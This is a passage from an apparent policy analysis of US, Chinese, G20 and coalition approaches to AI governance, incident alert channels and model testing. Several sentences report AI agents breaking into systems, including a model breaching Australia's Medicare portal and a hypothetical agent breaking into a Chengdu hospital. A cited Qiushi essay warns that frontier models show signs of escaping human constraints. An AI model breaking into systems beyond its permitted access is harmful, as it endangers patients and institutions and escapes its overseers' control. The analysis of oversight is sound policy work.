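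The ministers agreed on a statement the next day. Its six themes include "pro-innovation" policy, worker training, intellectual property and technical standards, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026). None of the six is about incident reporting. RYT9's Thai news report *G20 เห็นพ้องหลักการส่งเสริมนวัตกรรม AI เตือนกฎเข้มงวดเกินไปอาจฉุดเทคโนโลยี* adds that the ministers warned against overly strict rules for new technologies such as AI.

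The G20 cannot compel its members. Less than three weeks after this consensus, the leaders of Australia, Canada, Germany and Türkiye went further and backed the Call for Control, including its idea of a new institution.

As of early December, the G20's leaders had not yet held their Miami summit, which is scheduled for 14 and 15 December, according to Global Governance Media's *G20 USA The Miami Summit* (2026). *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (Patrick, 2026) cites sources who said that the United States had hollowed out the agenda. If they are right, Trump's meeting there with China's president, Xi Jinping, may matter more for AI than the leaders' joint statement.

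The United States prefers partnerships that it leads and that promote trade. The State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure supplies of semiconductors, AI and rare earths. The partnership is based on a non-binding declaration. Ten partners joined at its second summit, in June 2026, bringing the total to 24, and the United States and 34 other countries signed a separate statement supporting a pro-growth approach to AI.

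Pax Silica's first projects are about shipping. Tanner and colleagues report that the State Department plans to fund three agreements, worth between $1 million and $50 million, for a digital system to speed deliveries of chips, AI equipment and critical minerals. The work would begin with Panama's ports and customs offices. The system can record where a chip came from, but it has no role in passing on warnings about AI incidents, such as an AI agent breaking into a hospital's computers.

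Countries can join Pax Silica and still support stronger oversight. Germany, Kazakhstan, the Netherlands and the EU joined the partnership in June, and all four were among the first backers of the Call for Control (the EU through the European Commission).

The best argument for the American position is security. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, says American companies must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If he is right, rules that slowed only American developers would make the United States less safe. But this argument has less force against incident reporting, which need not slow anyone down, than against one-sided limits on development. A lead over China also does not protect against accidents with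 American models, such as when one broke into Australia's Medicare portal.

### The Chinese position

China's government supports international governance of AI and is setting up its own organisation for this purpose. Li Qiang, the premier, proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025. Xi Jinping, the president, promoted it at that year's Asia-Pacific summit, where the United States skipped the leaders' meeting. The organisation's 29 founding members signed up at a conference in Shanghai, where it will probably have its headquarters.

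Chinese officials describe the organisation as a platform for cooperation on innovation. At the same conference, China's planning agency published examples of AI projects from more than 20 countries and an action plan covering eight areas, including security governance. Tanner and colleagues mention no role for the organisation in inspecting developers or collecting warnings.

Xi takes a similar position in his speeches. In Shenzhen he called AI and the digital economy "the engines of innovation-driven growth" and promised $20 million for regional cooperation, according to Prokerala's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026). The money will support work on clean energy and small businesses as well as AI.

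The emphasis on development matches the UN's consultations, in which governments gave priority to capacity-building. A minister in Ghana might reasonably prefer an offer of computing power to a seat on a committee about frontier models. Western governments that want countries like Ghana to join a warning system will have to compete with that offer.

China has also shown some interest in shared testing and standards. In July the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, invited organisations around the world to pool their benchmarks and their ability to evaluate models. The same month Xi called for shared governance rules and technical standards, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

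In November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay on the problems of global AI governance. It warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. The party uses the journal to explain its thinking to officials, so the warning suggests that loss of control is now an acceptable subject for policy debate in China, although the essay does not commit the government to anything.

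China's openness to outside checks has not been tested. As long as the United States opposes any global regulator, Chinese leaders can support one without having to decide whether to let foreign inspectors into a Chinese laboratory. China's 2021 rules that stop researchers from sending details of undisclosed software flaws abroad are evidence against such openness. Al Jazeera reports that both Trump and Xi have rebuffed calls from the American technology industry to slow AI development.

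### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The two governments first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and the talks went badly. The current round began after Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its Mythos model had found previously unknown flaws in widely used software. The company refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to the model. When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to begin an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Bessent said one aim was to keep powerful models away from "nonstate actors".

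The leaders went further in Washington in September, setting up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreeing on a direct channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The two governments' announcements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical. The Americans wrote "super intelligence" where the Chinese wrote "AI", and said the next exchange would take place "by" November, while the Chinese said "in" November. *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) reports that Xi also told Trump they could jointly prevent the misuse of AI.

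On 10 November Bessent added that the two sides expected to exchange best practice in the dialogue on testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is the closest either government has come to proposing joint work on evaluation, but comparing methods is a much smaller step than letting the other side's experts test a model.

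Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans must be involved in any major military action that uses AI. The evidence for this agreement comes from the American side. The Chinese state news agency's account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), says Xi asked for more coordination on AI security and for AI to remain under human control, but does not mention a military agreement or the alert channel.

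By early December, neither government appeared to have announced that the promised November exchange had happened. Officials may have met privately or counted the Shenzhen summit as the exchange.

### Would the alert channel work?

Neither government has explained which incidents would justify an alert or what it would tell the other, as Berkowitz noted in September in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, public statements still did not reveal who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

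Suppose an American company's AI agent breaks into a hospital's computers in Chengdu. For the hospital to be warned, the company must first notice the break-in and tell the US government, though no federal law requires it to report. An American official must then judge the incident serious enough to report to China, and a Chinese official must answer and warn the hospital. The channel helps only with the last part of this process. In the Medicare case, most of the delay came earlier, before OpenAI had told any government.

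Sharing risk information also depends on each government answering the other's calls. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the country, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Named duty officers and practice alerts would reduce the risk of a call going unanswered.

Even if the channel works well, countries such as Australia and Kenya would still depend on their own contacts, because neither government has promised to pass on what it learns.

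Competition over chips is the most obvious threat to the talks. Three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese companies can rent computing power. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought the new curbs would test the détente. Xi still met Trump and asked for closer coordination on AI risks, which suggests that both governments can keep the chip dispute separate from talks on AI risks, at least for now.

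### Experts first, limits later

*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026), published by the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, recommends keeping the dialogue modest. Technical experts from government agencies would meet regularly to exchange research, test methods and safeguards, and neither side would have to give anything up in return. Limits on releasing models might come later, once the two sides had restored a minimum of trust.

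They blame the failure in Geneva partly on who attended. The United States sent technical experts, while China sent political and foreign-policy officials, and the discussion drifted into politics and trade. They argue that this time each delegation needs both senior officials and people who understand the technology.

They would begin with a short list of dangers:

- AI that helps people carry out cyberattacks.
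- AI that makes biological, chemical or nuclear weapons easier to build or use.
- Unreliable AI, such as faulty code or bad advice that could cripple critical infrastructure.

Export controls, Chinese access to American models and pressure on China to give up open-source AI would stay off the agenda. The experts could still discuss how to make open models more secure, since neither country has solved that problem.

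Other specialists want the United States and China to agree to more. MacCarthy and Schonander cite Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, who favours agreements that put some constraints on Chinese AI development and modest ones on American capabilities. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, thinks the talks could produce a system for managing crises, with agreed red lines on matters such as AI-enabled cyberattacks and the theft of models. The alert channel is a step towards such a system, but it does not include red lines.

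The modest approach is practical because neither side makes promises that need to be verified. It can also produce useful statements. In 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi both affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, though neither made this conditional on the other. Former officials quoted in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) say the talks could also give Washington insight into China's progress and weaknesses. China presumably hopes to learn the same about the United States, so both delegations have a reason to be guarded.

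The drawback is that each side can choose what to reveal. American experts could describe their biology tests at length without mentioning that a new model had done alarmingly well on them. Test methods are also awkward for rivals to share first, because Bucknall and colleagues judged evaluations riskier to share than common protocols. A better first task might be to agree on what counts as a serious AI incident. This would expose few secrets, and the alert channel cannot work properly without a shared definition.

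### What a coalition could do alone

Other governments can act without waiting for the United States and China. The table lists what a coalition such as the backers of the Call for Control could do on its own authority.

| Task | Within its power | Beyond its power |
|---|---|---|
| Test models | Examine open-weight models in full, and other released models as the public sees them | Examine an unreleased foreign model, or one without its safeguards, unless the developer agrees |
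| Collect warnings | Require reports from victims, hosting companies and businesses in member countries | Search a developer's logs abroad |
| Set conditions for sale | Demand tests, records and incident reports from companies that want customers there | Control a model that a company uses only internally |
| Limit development | Regulate developers and data centres in member countries | Regulate the roughly 90% of large-scale computing power in the United States and China |

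China's developers release most of their models openly, as MacCarthy and Schonander note, so a coalition could study those models without the Chinese government's permission. The coalition's institutes could remove the safeguards, test the models in Swahili or Finnish, and warn hospitals not to use one that leaks patient records. The leading American models are mostly closed, so outsiders can only query the public version. A coalition might therefore learn more about the inner workings of Chinese models than of American ones. In both cases, though, attackers would already have access to the model being tested.

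A coalition could also pool reports of incidents within its members' borders. Each member might require hospitals, banks and website hosts to report any break-in that looks like the work of an AI agent, and then send the other members a short notice within three days. The pooled reports could reveal a pattern that no single country would notice. If Canada, Kenya and Norway each reported one break-in that used the same method, their experts could ask the developer about all three together.

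This would help only with incidents that someone in a member country noticed, which rules out cases like the Medicare breach.

Conditions for market access are the coalition's strongest tool, because few developers could afford to lose the EU and a dozen other countries at once. But a company cannot meet a condition that its own government forbids, as the EU found when the American ban of June 2026 cut off its access to Mythos. The coalition would therefore do best to ask for things that the American and Chinese governments have little reason to block, such as prompt notice when a model harms people in a member country. Demanding early copies of the strongest models would raise the same security concerns that led to the June ban.

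The coalition has one source of influence that the figures for computing power don't include. The Netherlands, which backed the Call for Control, is home to ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. The Dutch government could in theory use export licences to press for safety rules, but it would be risking one of the country's most valuable companies. The United States also has influence over the machines' export because they contain American parts.

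The most serious gap is in models that nobody outside the developer has used. Tests of released products would not have covered the agents in the Hugging Face and Medicare incidents, and conditions for sale might not have applied to them. A coalition would need the consent of the developer or the help of the developer's home government to examine such models, and it could not verify a worldwide pause without both the United States and China.

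### Signs that either power is moving

Speeches and new summits are weak evidence that a government would take part, since they require very little of it. It would be a better sign if the government accepted a duty itself or shared information that was somewhat embarrassing to it.

For the United States, the events to watch are:

- The G20 leaders' text from Miami. Silence about new institutions would suggest a softer position than the White House took in September, and a sentence ruling them out would confirm it.
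- A federal law that makes developers report serious incidents. It would give American officials something to pass on to other governments.
- A return to the Network's joint tests. The American institute did not take part in the last one, in 2025.
- An American signature on the UK's planned Manchester Compact, especially if the text includes deadlines for incident reports.

For China, stronger evidence would include:

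- A role for the World AI Cooperation Organization in testing models or handling incidents, with results that non-members can see.
- A warning to a foreign government about a failure in a Chinese company's model.
- An exception to the 2021 rules that lets researchers tell foreign AI institutes about dangerous flaws.
- A joint test between a Chinese laboratory and a member of the Network, even on a harmless subject such as invented court cases.

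Some signs of participation would have to come from both governments, which could publish the kinds of incident that trigger an alert, name the offices that answer alerts, and announce that they had tested the channel. The best evidence would be a real alert that the recipient confirmed and acted on, though the public might not hear about it for years.

In July 2024 China suspended nuclear arms control talks with the United States because of American arms sales to Taiwan. If the AI talks continue through the next dispute over Taiwan or chips, other governments will have more reason to believe that both powers consider the talks worth protecting.
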